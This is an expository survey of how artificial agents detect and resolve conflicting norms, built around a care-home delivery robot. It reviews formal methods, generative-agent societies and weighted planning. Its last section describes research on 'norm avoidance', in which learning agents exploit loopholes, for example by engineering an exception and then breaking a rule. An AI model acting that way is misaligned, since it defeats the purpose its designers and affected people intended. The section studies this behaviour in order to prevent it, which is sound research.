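Obeying every candidate norm stops working when the norms conflict. If builders close the corridor, a robot that believes it must use the corridor cannot reach the garden, while one that believes only the dining room is forbidden can go through the conservatory. Cranefield and colleagues did not test how conflicting norms affect their cautious strategy.

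## Checking a new rule against the rules already held

A delivery robot at the care home must finish its morning round by noon. In its first week, nurses turn it back from the east corridor twice, at nine on Monday and at half past ten on Wednesday. It infers that robots must stay out of that corridor in the morning. But it has to use the corridor to reach some rooms on its round. If the robot adds the new rule to its list, every plan it makes will break one rule or the other.

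### Direct and indirect conflicts

Santos, Zahn and colleagues compare methods for detecting and resolving norm conflicts. They say that two norms conflict when fulfilling one violates the other. In a direct conflict, one rule requires an act that another forbids. If a supervisor had ordered the robot to drive down the east corridor at ten every morning, the robot could find the conflict just by comparing the two rules.

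In an indirect conflict, the two rules concern different acts, such as finishing deliveries by noon and staying out of the east corridor. To notice the conflict, the robot has to know which rooms open off the corridor and that they have no other entrance. If its map leaves out a back door, it will see a conflict where there is none. Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, give the example of agents that may move from place to place but must not fly. These rules conflict only where flying is the only way to get around.

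That example pairs a prohibition with a permission. An agent could respect both by staying where it is, but Vasconcelos and colleagues still count this as a conflict. The agent has reason to resolve it because its rules would otherwise both allow and forbid the same flight.

### Finding the overlap and narrowing a rule

In their system, a norm records whether it obliges, permits or forbids, whom it covers, which action it concerns and within what limits. It also has three dates, for when somebody introduced it, when it takes effect and when it expires. A prohibition conflicts with an obligation or a permission if the two pass three tests:

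1. They can apply to the same agent, in the same role, doing the same action.
2. At least one case falls within the limits of both.
3. They are in force at the same time.

The robot's two rules fail the first test, because delivering a parcel and being in a corridor are different actions. The system therefore also uses domain axioms, which list what an action involves. Delivering to a room, for example, involves collecting a parcel, stopping outside the door and handing the parcel over. The obligation to deliver becomes an obligation to do each of these things, and the system can compare the obligation to stop outside the door with the ban on being in the corridor.

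The system breaks down prohibitions in the same way, which is harder to justify because a ban on evacuating an area would also become a ban on gathering intelligence about it.

Suppose the robot's round covers doors 1 to 24, and doors 15 to 30 open off the east corridor.

| Rule | Doors | Times |
|---|---|---|
| The robot must stop outside these doors | 1–24 | 9:00–12:00 |
| The robot must not be outside these doors | 15–30 | 6:00–12:00 |
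| Overlap | 15–24 | 9:00–12:00 |

To remove the overlap, the program keeps one rule and narrows the other. If it keeps the obligation, it makes four copies of the ban and adds to each the reverse of one of the obligation's four limits. Two of the copies are empty, because there is no door below 1 and the ban already ends at noon. The other two forbid the robot to be outside doors 25 to 30 at any time in the morning, and outside doors 15 to 30 before nine. If the program keeps the ban instead, only doors 1 to 14 remain on the robot's round.

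Both results are consistent, but neither is obviously what the home wants. A person might suggest delivering the last ten parcels at five past twelve. The program can't propose this because it can only remove cases from rules.

The overlap test can also report a conflict that doesn't exist. If the ban ended at eleven, the robot could deliver to the corridor in the last hour and obey both rules. The test would still find a conflict between nine and eleven, because it treats an obligation as covering every time within its limits, even though the robot needs to visit each door only once. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally require only one suitable value, but they use the simpler reading in the paper and say that their approach can be extended.

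Their main example shows a more serious risk. A commander must evacuate stranded aid workers, but helicopters must not fly in bad weather. The program can resolve the conflict by exempting this one flight from the ban, although the weather is still dangerous. Or it can make an exception to the rule against sharing intelligence, so that a partner team can fly in from a safer base. The researchers leave the choice to the commander. An agent that had inferred the flying ban by watching others might not know the reason for it, and so could not tell which exception was safe.

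### Which rule should give way

Vasconcelos and colleagues let designers write policies that determine which of two conflicting rules the program narrows. They draw on three legal principles, which favour the rule from the higher authority, the later rule, and the more specific rule. They formalise the first two. An observer may not have the information it needs to apply any of these principles to a rule it has only inferred.

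To apply the first principle, the robot must know who made each rule. The manager set the noon deadline, but the robot inferred the corridor ban from two reprimands. The nurses may have been enforcing the manager's rule, a rule of their own or a fire regulation that outranks them all.

The second principle depends on when somebody introduced a rule, but the robot knows only when it learned the rule. The corridor ban may be 20 years older than the deadline. If the robot went by when it learned each rule, its latest inference would always override the rules it already held, even if that inference rested on a single misunderstood remark.

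To apply the third principle, the robot must know exactly what each rule covers. The scope of an inferred rule often depends on how the robot chooses between candidates that fit its observations equally well. If its method prefers narrow rules, the rules it infers will win every conflict with broader ones. A preference built in by the designers would then decide the outcome, rather than anything the group had done.

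The principles can also conflict. For example, the deadline may come from a higher authority while the ban is more specific, so someone has to rank the principles as well.

If no policy applies, the program narrows the new rule. This protects established rules from hasty inferences, but the result then depends on the order of learning. If the robot had misunderstood the deadline and then correctly learned the ban, the program would narrow the ban to fit the mistake.

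Narrowing can also take a lot of computation. If a new rule conflicted with ten old ones, each with four limits, and the program always narrowed the new one, the new rule could be split into 4¹⁰ pieces, or about a million. Narrowing the ten old rules instead would produce at most 40 pieces if the new rule also had four limits. The researchers consider the worst case unlikely in practice.

### Taking a rule back

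If the manager later abolishes the noon deadline and the program only deletes that obligation, the robot's corridor ban will still have a gap for deliveries that are no longer urgent. Vasconcelos and colleagues solve this by having the program save the full set of norms before each addition. To remove a norm, the program restores the set saved before that norm was added, then adds the later norms again in their original order. Without the deadline, the corridor ban no longer conflicts with another norm and regains its full scope.

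This account of norm revision suits a learner that makes mistakes, because removing a mistaken rule also undoes its effects on other rules. But the program has to be told which rule to remove. Removing an older rule also takes more work, because the program has to add back everything it learned afterwards. The researchers suggest allowing only the most recent rules to be removed. That would be awkward for a newcomer, because its earliest inferences rest on the least evidence and are probably the ones it most often needs to withdraw.

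### Accepting the rules that fit together best

In *Deductive coherence and norm adoption* (2009), Joseph, Sierra and colleagues describe an agent that reconsiders its beliefs, desires, intentions and norms together whenever it learns something new, without assuming that its existing rules are correct. The method builds on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, in which people accept the combination of ideas that fits together best.

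The agent represents its ideas as points in a network. A link between two points has a positive weight of up to 1 if they support each other and a negative weight down to −1 if they contradict each other. The agent then divides the points into accepted and rejected ones. This satisfies a positive link if both ends are on the same side, and a negative link if they are on opposite sides. The strength of a division is

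strength = sum of the weights of the satisfied links, ignoring minus signs / number of links

The coherence of the network is the greatest strength that any division achieves.

A simplified version of the robot's problem has the same logical form as the paper's small example. It contains four statements:

- Deadline: the robot finishes by noon.
- Map: to finish by noon, the robot must use the corridor in the morning.
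- Use: the robot uses the corridor in the morning.
- Ban: the robot does not use the corridor in the morning.

The first three statements support one another, and each of the three links between them has a weight of 0.5. The ban contradicts "use" directly, so that link has a weight of −1. The ban's links to the deadline and the map each have a weight of −0.5, because it contradicts the two together but neither alone.

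| Accepted | Rejected | Satisfied weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, map, use | Ban | 3.5 | 0.58 |
| Map, ban | Deadline, use | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Deadline, ban | Map, use | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| All four | None | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The best division separates the ban from the other three statements. The formula gives this division the same strength whichever side the robot accepts, so the robot needs another criterion to choose. Among other criteria, Joseph and colleagues suggest preferring the larger set or the more closely connected one. Here, both lead the robot to reject the ban.

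A sensible person might instead trust the map, respect the ban and accept being late. This choice scores only 0.33, partly because the measure treats the map and the ban as opposed even after the person has given up the deadline. The robot could change the result by adding statements, for example that two nurses objected to its presence. Joseph and colleagues propose including beliefs about what other agents think, but their case study leaves them out.

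The case study concerns a treaty between Indian states over shared water. In 1892, one state considers an obligation to release 300 billion cubic feet of water a year, under threat of attack. Adding the obligation and the related beliefs lowers the network's coherence from 0.32 to 0.225, but no two ideas contradict each other, so the state accepts the treaty. Coherence drops because the new links are weak, and when the agent accepts everything, coherence is the average weight of the links. By 1991, economic growth has raised the state's own demand for water. This creates a contradiction, so the state rejects the obligation and decides to break the treaty.

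In the treaty example, rejecting a norm means deciding not to obey it, since nobody doubts that the treaty exists. The delivery robot, however, must first work out whether the home has a corridor ban at all. If desires and plans count towards coherence, the robot may stop believing in a rule because it is inconvenient. Joseph and colleagues distinguish recognising a norm from evaluating it, and offer their method for evaluation. It would be safer for a newcomer to settle what the rules are from the evidence, and only then consider how they fit its goals.

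Finding the best division is also computationally hard. Thirty statements can be divided in more than 500 million ways, so larger networks need approximate methods. The researchers left experimental evaluation of their case study to future work.

### How CRSEC checks and merges rules

Language-model agents usually hold their norms as sentences. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a comparison of these agents with classic multi-agent systems, notes that such norms are rarely expressed in formal logic. A program that compares numerical limits therefore can't check them directly. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), Ren, Cui and colleagues use a language model to check norms. Their architecture, CRSEC, is named for its modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance.

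A few agents start with norms of their own and try to persuade the others. After a conversation, or after reflecting on what it has observed, an agent asks the language model whether the episode suggests a norm. If so, it stores a sentence such as "No smoking indoors", along with an importance score from 1 to 100. It also records whether the norm is injunctive, meaning that it says what people ought to do, or descriptive, meaning that it says what most people do. The rule stays inactive until the language model has answered four questions:

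1. Does the rule match the conversation or thought it came from?
2. Is it new, or does the agent already have it?
3. Is the label "injunctive" or "descriptive" correct?
4. Is it free of conflict with the agent's active norms?

A rule that fails any of these checks remains inactive. The prompt for the fourth check gives an example of a direct conflict, in which two norms have "completely opposite" meanings. "Finish by noon" and "Stay out of the east corridor in the morning" are not opposites, and the prompt contains no map of the building. A capable model might still check how the robot would reach the rooms, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so.

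The agent merges its norms when their importance scores add up to more than 350. It sorts them by theme, writes a general norm for each group and puts it through the same four checks. If the general norm passes, the agent deactivates the specific ones. Human evaluators noticed that most scores were between 80 and 100, so an agent would pass the threshold after about four or five norms.

Merging rules shortens the list but can lose the part of a rule that matters. In an example from the prompt, a ban on taking photos in public restrooms and a rule about being considerate in public spaces become "Respect personal boundaries and comfort in public spaces". The corridor ban might similarly become "Be considerate in corridors". This would remove the conflict with the deadline, but only because the robot would no longer know which corridor to avoid or when.

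### What the CRSEC experiments measured

Ren and colleagues tested CRSEC with ten agents in a simulated café, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They ran the simulation five times, for two simulated days each. Three agents campaigned for norms from the start. By the end of the second day, all ten agents had adopted and were following "No smoking indoors" and "Be quiet in public". A norm of tipping after meals also emerged in every run, but took longer.

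One agent, Carlos, was a habitual smoker. A pregnant customer asked him to stop, and he apologised but lit another cigarette 12 minutes later. Another agent then told him that smoking inside was strictly prohibited. The rule passed the four checks, and the next day Carlos reminded someone else of it. His liking for cigarettes did not block the rule because the conflict check compares a new norm only with other norms, not with the agent's preferences.

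Thirty people also rated samples of the agents' output on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how far they agreed with it.

| What they rated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Creating norms | 6.44 |
| Planning in line with norms | 6.43 |
| Merging norms | 5.97 |
| Checking new norms | 5.14 |
| Finding norms in observations | 5.13 |
| Overall | 5.63 |

Raters gave the lowest scores to the two steps that matter most to a newcomer, finding norms in what it observes and checking them. They said that the agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of extracting a norm from it, and that the agents failed to distinguish important norms from less important ones. None of these scores measures how often the check caught a real conflict. Ren and colleagues also report that social conflicts almost disappeared, but these were clashes between agents, such as a smoker annoying another customer, not contradictions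 within one agent's set of norms.

### Newer systems

More recent systems mostly avoid the problem or address a different one. The agents that Gupta and colleagues studied in 2026 share a limited resource and vote on a rule each round. The winning rule governs the next round, so in effect the latest rule always takes priority. Anagnou and Salge mention a 2025 design in which a second language model compares an agent's responses with social expectations. This could catch a violation, but it doesn't check whether the expectations are consistent with one another.

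The Theory of Mind module that Wynn and colleagues tested criticises and rewrites its description of the norm after each debate. However, its main test, like NormGym, involved only one norm at a time, so neither study measured what a model does when a newly learned norm contradicts one it already has.

The closest recent test concerns memory. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) gives language-model agents personal records with contradictions that the records alone cannot resolve. It scores whether an agent notices the contradiction, reasons about its source, adjusts its confidence and seeks the missing information without misrepresenting the records. The agents were weakest at asking for clarification. A robot that has inferred two incompatible rules needs much the same abilities, but it would also have to consider who might sanction it.

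### When the conflict means the new rule is wrong

All these methods work worst when the agent has misidentified the new rule. Perhaps a cleaner was mopping the corridor both times the nurses turned the robot back, and the real rule is that robots must keep off wet floors. Narrowing the supposed morning ban would then give the robot an exception to a rule that nobody holds. The robot would keep out of the corridor before nine for no reason and still drive over wet floors at ten.

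The robot could have treated the conflict as evidence against the morning ban, because people who give a robot a noon deadline seldom also have a rule that makes the deadline impossible to meet. Suppose the two reprimands fit the morning ban and the wet-floor rule equally well, and the robot considers an impossible combination of rules a tenth as likely as a workable one. The conflict then raises the probability of the wet-floor rule from 50% to 91%.

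This evidence should not be decisive, because groups sometimes have incompatible rules, especially if different departments make them. If a nurse later stops the robot in the corridor when the floor is dry, the reprimand is 98 times as likely under the morning ban, based on the probabilities from Cranefield and colleagues' experiments. The probability of the morning ban then rises to 91%. The robot should also reconsider its other assumptions, since the deadline may apply only to meals, or there may be a second way into the rooms.

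None of the methods described here uses a conflict in this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat every norm as given, so a conflict can change a rule's scope but not the agent's confidence that the rule exists. CRSEC rejects a new norm that conflicts with an old one, however much evidence supports the new norm, without re-examining the old one. Its first check looks for misunderstandings, but the agent doesn't repeat that check when the fourth finds a conflict. Joseph and colleagues come closest, since their agent can give up either the new rule or an old belief. But their measure doesn't calculate how probable the observations would be under each possible rule.

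Cranefield and colleagues do calculate this, but they score one norm at a time, so a clash between two candidates affects neither score. Their model of how agents choose plans could account for such clashes if the observer scored sets of rules instead. The model predicts that an agent that has decided to comply will carry out no plan if every available plan would break the norm. The observer could apply the same prediction to a set of rules that no available plan can satisfy. At a compliance rate of 99%, the odds of that set would then fall by a factor of 100 for each agent seen working normally.

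Such evidence has to come from agents that are subject to both rules. If a second robot has the same deadline and drives down the corridor at ten without anyone objecting, the ban on using the corridor in the morning is probably too broad. If it waits until noon and nobody complains about late parcels, the deadline is probably flexible. If it gets into trouble every day whichever it does, the conflict may be real, and the first robot has to decide which rule to break. A home with only one robot offers no such comparison, so the robot would do better to ask the manager how to reach room 20 before noon.

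## Deciding what to do when rules and goals conflict

Suppose the manager is away when the delivery robot reaches the east corridor at half past ten with ten parcels left. It can drive in and perhaps break the morning ban, or wait until noon and miss its deadline. If both rules are real, correcting its list of rules won't tell it what the home would prefer. It has to choose which rule to break, and it may also have its own goals to consider.

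### From a belief to a goal in EMIL-A

EMIL-A's recognition module gives an agent beliefs about norms, and two further modules determine whether the agent acts on them. The adoption module can turn a normative belief into a normative goal. According to Cecconi and colleagues, an agent adopts others' wishes as its own goals only if it expects this to serve a goal it already has. For example, the robot might adopt the corridor ban to avoid reprimands. If it stops believing that the ban exists, it drops the new goal.

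The compliance module then carries out the goal, unless the agent has already achieved it or it conflicts with more important goals. In either case, the module suspends the goal until circumstances change. The robot could suspend its goal of avoiding the corridor, deliver the ten parcels and then stay out for the rest of the morning.

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, built a simple version of both modules. Their agents know that a norm exists and that breaking it can bring punishment. They estimate the risk of punishment from experience, and break the norm if their estimate is 30% or less. A robot that had seen ten people use the corridor and two of them reprimanded would estimate the risk at 20% and drive in, however much the ban mattered to the residents, because its only reason to comply is to avoid a reprimand.

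### How salience rises and falls

The same research group gave its agents a second reason to comply. EMIL-I-A, an extended version of the architecture, keeps track of each norm's salience, the measure of how active the norm appears to be. Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, use these weights:

| What the agent registers | Weight |
|---|---|
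| Its own compliance or violation | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Others complying | +0.33 |
| Others violating the norm unpunished | −0.66 |
| A penalty without any message | +0.33 |
| A sanction that also tells the offender about the norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody invoking the norm | +0.99 |

The values come from a 1990 study of littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. After each round, the agent adds up the evidence:

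new salience = old salience + (sum of weight × frequency) / k

Here k is a scaling factor, and the agent keeps the result between 0 and 1. It adds or subtracts 0.99 for its own conduct. The other frequencies are proportions, such as the share of neighbours who complied.

Suppose k is 10 and a norm's salience is 0.5. The robot complies, 80% of its neighbours comply, and the other 20% violate the norm unpunished. The sum is 0.99 + 0.26 − 0.13 = 1.12, so salience rises to 0.61. If the robot had violated the norm, salience would have fallen to 0.41.

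An agent's own conduct therefore has a large effect on the salience it assigns to the norm. If the robot complies while everyone else in the home violates the norm unpunished, the sum is still 0.99 − 0.66 = 0.33, so salience rises. The 2010 version is less prone to this problem because it multiplies the weights by the number of neighbours instead of their share, so two unpunished violators are enough to outweigh the agent's own compliance.

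### Habits and how an agent breaks them

EMIL-I-A agents stop comparing costs and benefits once a norm has become a habit. In the 2015 version, this happens when the norm's salience has reached 1 and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row. The agent then complies automatically, although it keeps updating the norm's salience. The researchers call this internalisation. They also describe deeper forms, such as that of a vegetarian who gave up meat for ethical reasons and now simply dislikes it, but they leave these for later work.

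Habits make a norm more robust when enforcement lapses. In the 2010 study, 100 agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Ten agents taught the norm of cooperation from the start. Some of the others could internalise it as a habit, and the rest only learned which action had brought the best results. In one experiment, punishment became impossible after step 600, around the time the agents that could internalise the norm had done so. Cooperation lasted longer when more agents could internalise the norm. When few could, the others soon began to exploit their partners, the norm's salience fell, and even the agents that had internalised it went back to calculating whether to cooperate.

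Andrighetto and colleagues do not recommend a population of only internalisers. Internalisers need other agents to break an obsolete norm, because otherwise nothing prompts them to reconsider it. In a care home staffed entirely by robots that comply out of habit, each robot's compliance would keep the norm salient for the others.

A clash between instructions can also interrupt a habit. A driver who stops at red lights without thinking may see a police officer waving her on. She then has to block the routine and decide which instruction takes priority. EMIL-I-A follows whichever norm is more salient. If an ambulance approaches, for example, it compares the salience of stopping at a red light with that of clearing the road. A separate module gives each urgent event its own salience value. If that value is higher than the salience of the usual norms, the agent does what the emergency requires.

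This design leaves open how urgent an event has to be. A norm that has just become a habit has a salience of 1, so if urgency uses the same scale, no event's urgency can exceed it. Permanently dropping a habit is harder still, because the norm's salience has to fall to 0 and another norm for the same situation has to be more salient. Villatoro and colleagues chose these strict conditions so that agents would not keep switching between two norms of similar strength.

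Researchers tested the design in a simulated market for web services. One norm required agents always to share their services, while the other required them to share only as long as they could still provide good quality. Agents that could internalise norms cooperated more and adapted better to changes than agents that considered only their own advantage. This is evidence that salience helps agents adapt to changing conditions, but weaker evidence that the more salient norm is the right one to obey in a conflict. For example, staff may remind visitors every day to wipe their feet but hardly ever mention that the fire exit must stay clear. If a robot could obey only one of these rules and chose the more salient one, it would block the exit.

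### A fixed order in BOID

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) uses a ranking that doesn't change with what the agent sees. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions (commitments from earlier decisions) and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if this holds, then conclude that".

The agent starts with its observations and applies its belief rules until they produce nothing new. It then applies one rule from the next component in the order, returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences, and continues. It skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts something it has already concluded. Earlier components can therefore block later ones.

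The four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that begin with beliefs, because an agent that put desires before beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. They call an agent social if it puts obligations before desires, and selfish if it does the reverse.

In one example, an employee intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel. Her employer requires her not to spend too much, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The table follows the paper's description of the case because the rules printed for its program contain a small error.

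| Component | Social agent | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third | Obligation: do not overspend, so take a cheap hotel | Desire: take a good hotel, so the trip costs too much |
| Fourth | Desire for a good hotel: blocked | Obligation not to overspend: blocked |
| Result | Cheap hotel | Good hotel |

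The two agents have the same rules and differ only in the order of the last two components. Both put intentions second, which makes them stable but slow to respond to new norms. With either order, if the delivery robot already intends to drive through the corridor when it learns of the ban, it drives through anyway unless something makes it reconsider its plan. It would change the plan if it put obligations before intentions.

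The agent returns to its beliefs after every step, so it can consider further consequences before it commits. Broersen and colleagues borrow the example of Al, who has promised incompatible favours to Bob and Chris. A norm also requires Al to tell Bob if he won't help him. Bob's favour may be trivial, but Al would look unreliable if he let Bob down without telling him. Al would miss this if he compared only the two promises, so a BOID agent works out a complete set of conclusions for each choice.

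Ordering the components does not resolve a conflict within one of them. Al's promises are both obligations, as are the robot's deadline and corridor ban. The simplest version of BOID solves this by giving every rule its own rank. A more flexible version allows ties, builds several complete sets of conclusions and passes them to another component, which selects one. The researchers list ways of selecting, including at random, and admit that all have drawbacks. In one version of their test program, the agent applies the rules within a component in the order they appear in the file.

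### Putting a price on each violation

A fixed order also ignores how likely a violation is and how long it would last. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) instead give each norm a weight and let the agent plan for uncertain outcomes. They write each norm in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "at some point", "next" and "until". The corridor ban becomes "always: if it is morning, the robot is not in the corridor", and the deadline becomes "always: if it is past noon, the parcels are at their doors".

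If an agent can satisfy all its norms, it should. If it can't, every plan has a probability of zero of satisfying them all, so that probability no longer separates a good plan from a terrible one. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend a norm for one time step at a time, at a price. For a path τ and a norm i, the violation cost is

Vᵢ(τ) = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the ignored steps t

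The agent may ignore whichever steps it likes, as long as the rest of the path satisfies the norm. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later violations count for less. With weights wᵢ, the agent looks for the plan that minimises the expected value of

w₁V₁(τ) + w₂V₂(τ) + … + wₙVₙ(τ)

Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and prevent injury to people (40,000). Suppose somebody is talking while walking towards a dangerous mess. Warning them takes one step and incurs a penalty of 5. If staying silent carries a 1% risk of an injury that counts for one step, the expected penalty is 400, so the robot interrupts. If the risk is only 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 4, so the robot stays silent.

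The discount factor also affects these priorities. At γ = 0.99, violating a norm forever carries the same total penalty as violating it for 100 undiscounted steps. The penalty for permanently dirty rooms is then at most 100, so the robot would never accept an immediate step of damage, with a penalty of 200, to get them clean. At γ = 0.999, the penalty for permanent dirt is up to 1,000, and the robot would accept the damage. A designer who wants one norm to take absolute priority has to check both the penalties and the discount factor.

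Kasenberg and Scheutz also assume that a violation is worse the longer it lasts. They concede that this is probably untrue of real moral norms. A robot that knocks a resident over in one second has done more harm than one that blocks her way for a minute. Computation also limits the method, because at every step the agent considers each combination of norms it could suspend. Four norms give 16 combinations, but 30 give more than a billion.

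### How uncertainty could enter the weight

The method treats every norm as certain, but a learned norm may not exist. An agent can allow for this by multiplying the norm's weight by the probability that the norm is real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents in the orchard scale their penalty for breaking a norm in much the same way. For any fixed plan, multiplying the weights by these probabilities gives the exact expected penalty, because the total penalty is a weighted sum.

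Suppose the delivery robot can either spend ten minutes in the corridor and finish its round on time, or wait until noon and finish 20 minutes late. The penalty is 2 for each minute of lateness and, if the ban is real, 6 for each minute in the corridor. The example ignores discounting, which makes little difference over so short a time.

| Probability that the ban is real | Expected cost of driving in | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
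|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 40 | Wait |
| 67% | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 50% | 30 | 40 | Drive in |
| 10% | 6 | 40 | Drive in |

The robot can also consider rival explanations together, without first settling on one rule. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to the morning ban and 50% to a rule that robots must keep off wet floors, with a penalty of 60 for breaking either. On a dry morning, driving in has an expected penalty of 30, so the robot drives in. On a wet morning, driving in would break the real rule whichever it is, so the penalty is 60 and the robot waits.

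The agent still needs the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (*Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, 2018) estimate them from the behaviour of an agent whose norms conflict. Their algorithm looks for weights under which actions with low violation costs match the observed actions as closely as possible. In their test, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid. One norm requires it always to be in the top-left cell, and another forbids the cell in between. The direct route takes two moves but crosses the forbidden cell, while the detour around it takes four.

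If every move succeeded and there were no discounting, the detour would add two steps away from the top-left cell, while the direct route would put the agent in the forbidden cell for one step. An observer that sees the agent take the detour can conclude that the prohibition weighs at least twice as much as the other norm. To tell whether the prohibition weighs three times as much or a hundred times, the observer needs to see other conflicts. In the actual test, moves succeeded only 80% of the time. The demonstrations came from the researchers' own planning algorithm, so the observer's model of the agent was correct from the start.

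A robot that learns weights for norms still needs a separate estimate of the probability that each norm exists. If people often use the corridor in the morning, the ban may be a minor rule or no rule at all, and both would produce a low weight. The difference hardly affects a single decision, which depends only on the product of weight and probability, but it does affect learning. One more reprimand should make the robot surer that the ban is real, but not necessarily that breaking it is serious.

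### When a doubtful norm meets a firm duty

Suppose the robot is 50% sure that the corridor ban exists, and the manager has confirmed the deadline in writing. The three approaches treat the ban differently.

| Approach | What determines the choice | Effect of the weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EMIL-I-A | Which norm is more salient | It may keep the ban from becoming a belief, and afterwards counts only through salience |
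| BOID | The order of the rules | None |
| Weighted violation | Expected cost | It halves the weight of the ban |

An EMIL-I-A robot might never face a conflict, because a candidate norm with too little support does not become a normative belief. If the ban passes the threshold, the robot no longer keeps a record of how narrowly it passed. Two nurses who each say "You mustn't be here" could then make the ban more salient than a deadline that nobody has mentioned for weeks. The manager's written confirmation would count as one more mention of the deadline.

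If a BOID robot's program adds learned rules at the bottom of its list of obligations, the existing rules always override them, even after a hundred reprimands. If it adds them at the top, one misunderstanding can override a deadline. The designers could rank each rule by the strength of its evidence, but a ranking still can't account for a slight chance of serious harm mattering more than a certain inconvenience.

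The weighted approach suits a newcomer best because only it separates how likely a norm is to exist from how serious it would be to break it, but it also needs the most information. Somebody has to set a penalty for breaking a rule that the robot barely understands, and an exaggerated penalty can make even a far-fetched rule decisive. With a penalty of 10,000 a minute, the robot would stay out of the corridor even if it thought the rule was only 1% likely to exist. When a decision depends on a guess like this, asking a nurse is a better use of the robot's time than refining the calculation.

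### Reinforcement learners that create their own exceptions

An agent can also escape a conflict by making a norm stop applying. In a thesis presented in Luxembourg in March 2026, Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which the agent follows the letter of a norm but "circumvents its intended purpose by exploiting loopholes". For example, some people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly because dog owners were allowed outside.

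The thesis describes a version of Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, except in self-defence when an orange ghost is next to it. Eating ghosts earns points, so a reinforcement learner has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. In another example, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late and then speeds. Alcaraz distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a faulty measure of its task but performs the task badly. The tram does its job, but in a way its designers did not intend.

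The formal definition concerns an agent that does what a norm forbids while an exception is in force. This counts as avoidance unless the agent has an excuse, and there are two possible excuses:

- Something outside the agent caused the exception, and no route to its goal complies with the norm.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have avoided it.

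Read literally, the thesis requires both excuses at once, but either one is enough in its test cases. For example, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the only road, but not if there is a detour.

To apply this to a learning agent, Alcaraz treats the agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The simplest of three proposed methods ranks the agent's aims in a fixed order, much as BOID does. The agent first minimises violations, then minimises its use of exceptions for which it is responsible, and then maximises its reward. A second method also favours reaching the goal by a fully compliant route. The third, Lex-O, additionally lets the agent use an exception that arose while it was properly pursuing another goal.

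Alcaraz tested the methods on six small examples that cover the possible combinations of three factors: who caused the exception, whether a compliant route exists and whether the agent has a second goal. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one of the six. The simplest method succeeded in four, the second in five and Lex-O in all six. The examples are deterministic and contain one norm each, and the methods were designed with these distinctions in mind, so the scores show that the methods do what the definition requires, but not how often avoidance would occur in a large environment. Whether the second method's one failure counts as a failure is also a matter of judgment. In that example, a household that shares energy with its neighbours becomes entitled to buy more for itself. Alcaraz thinks the household should do both, and suggests the second method to anyone who disagrees.

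The other approaches do not prevent avoidance. Suppose the delivery robot learns that it may enter the corridor in the morning if a resident calls it. A robot that minimises weighted violations could park in front of a resident's door until he calls to complain, and then make its deliveries without incurring a violation. Nobody would reprimand it for entering the corridor, so it would see no evidence that it had misunderstood the rule. Alcaraz expects agents that learn from demonstrations to be safer, if the demonstrators do not exploit exceptions themselves.

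The test of responsibility does not yet handle cooperation between agents. If one robot blocks the door and another answers the call, the second robot would pass the test because it did not cause the exception.
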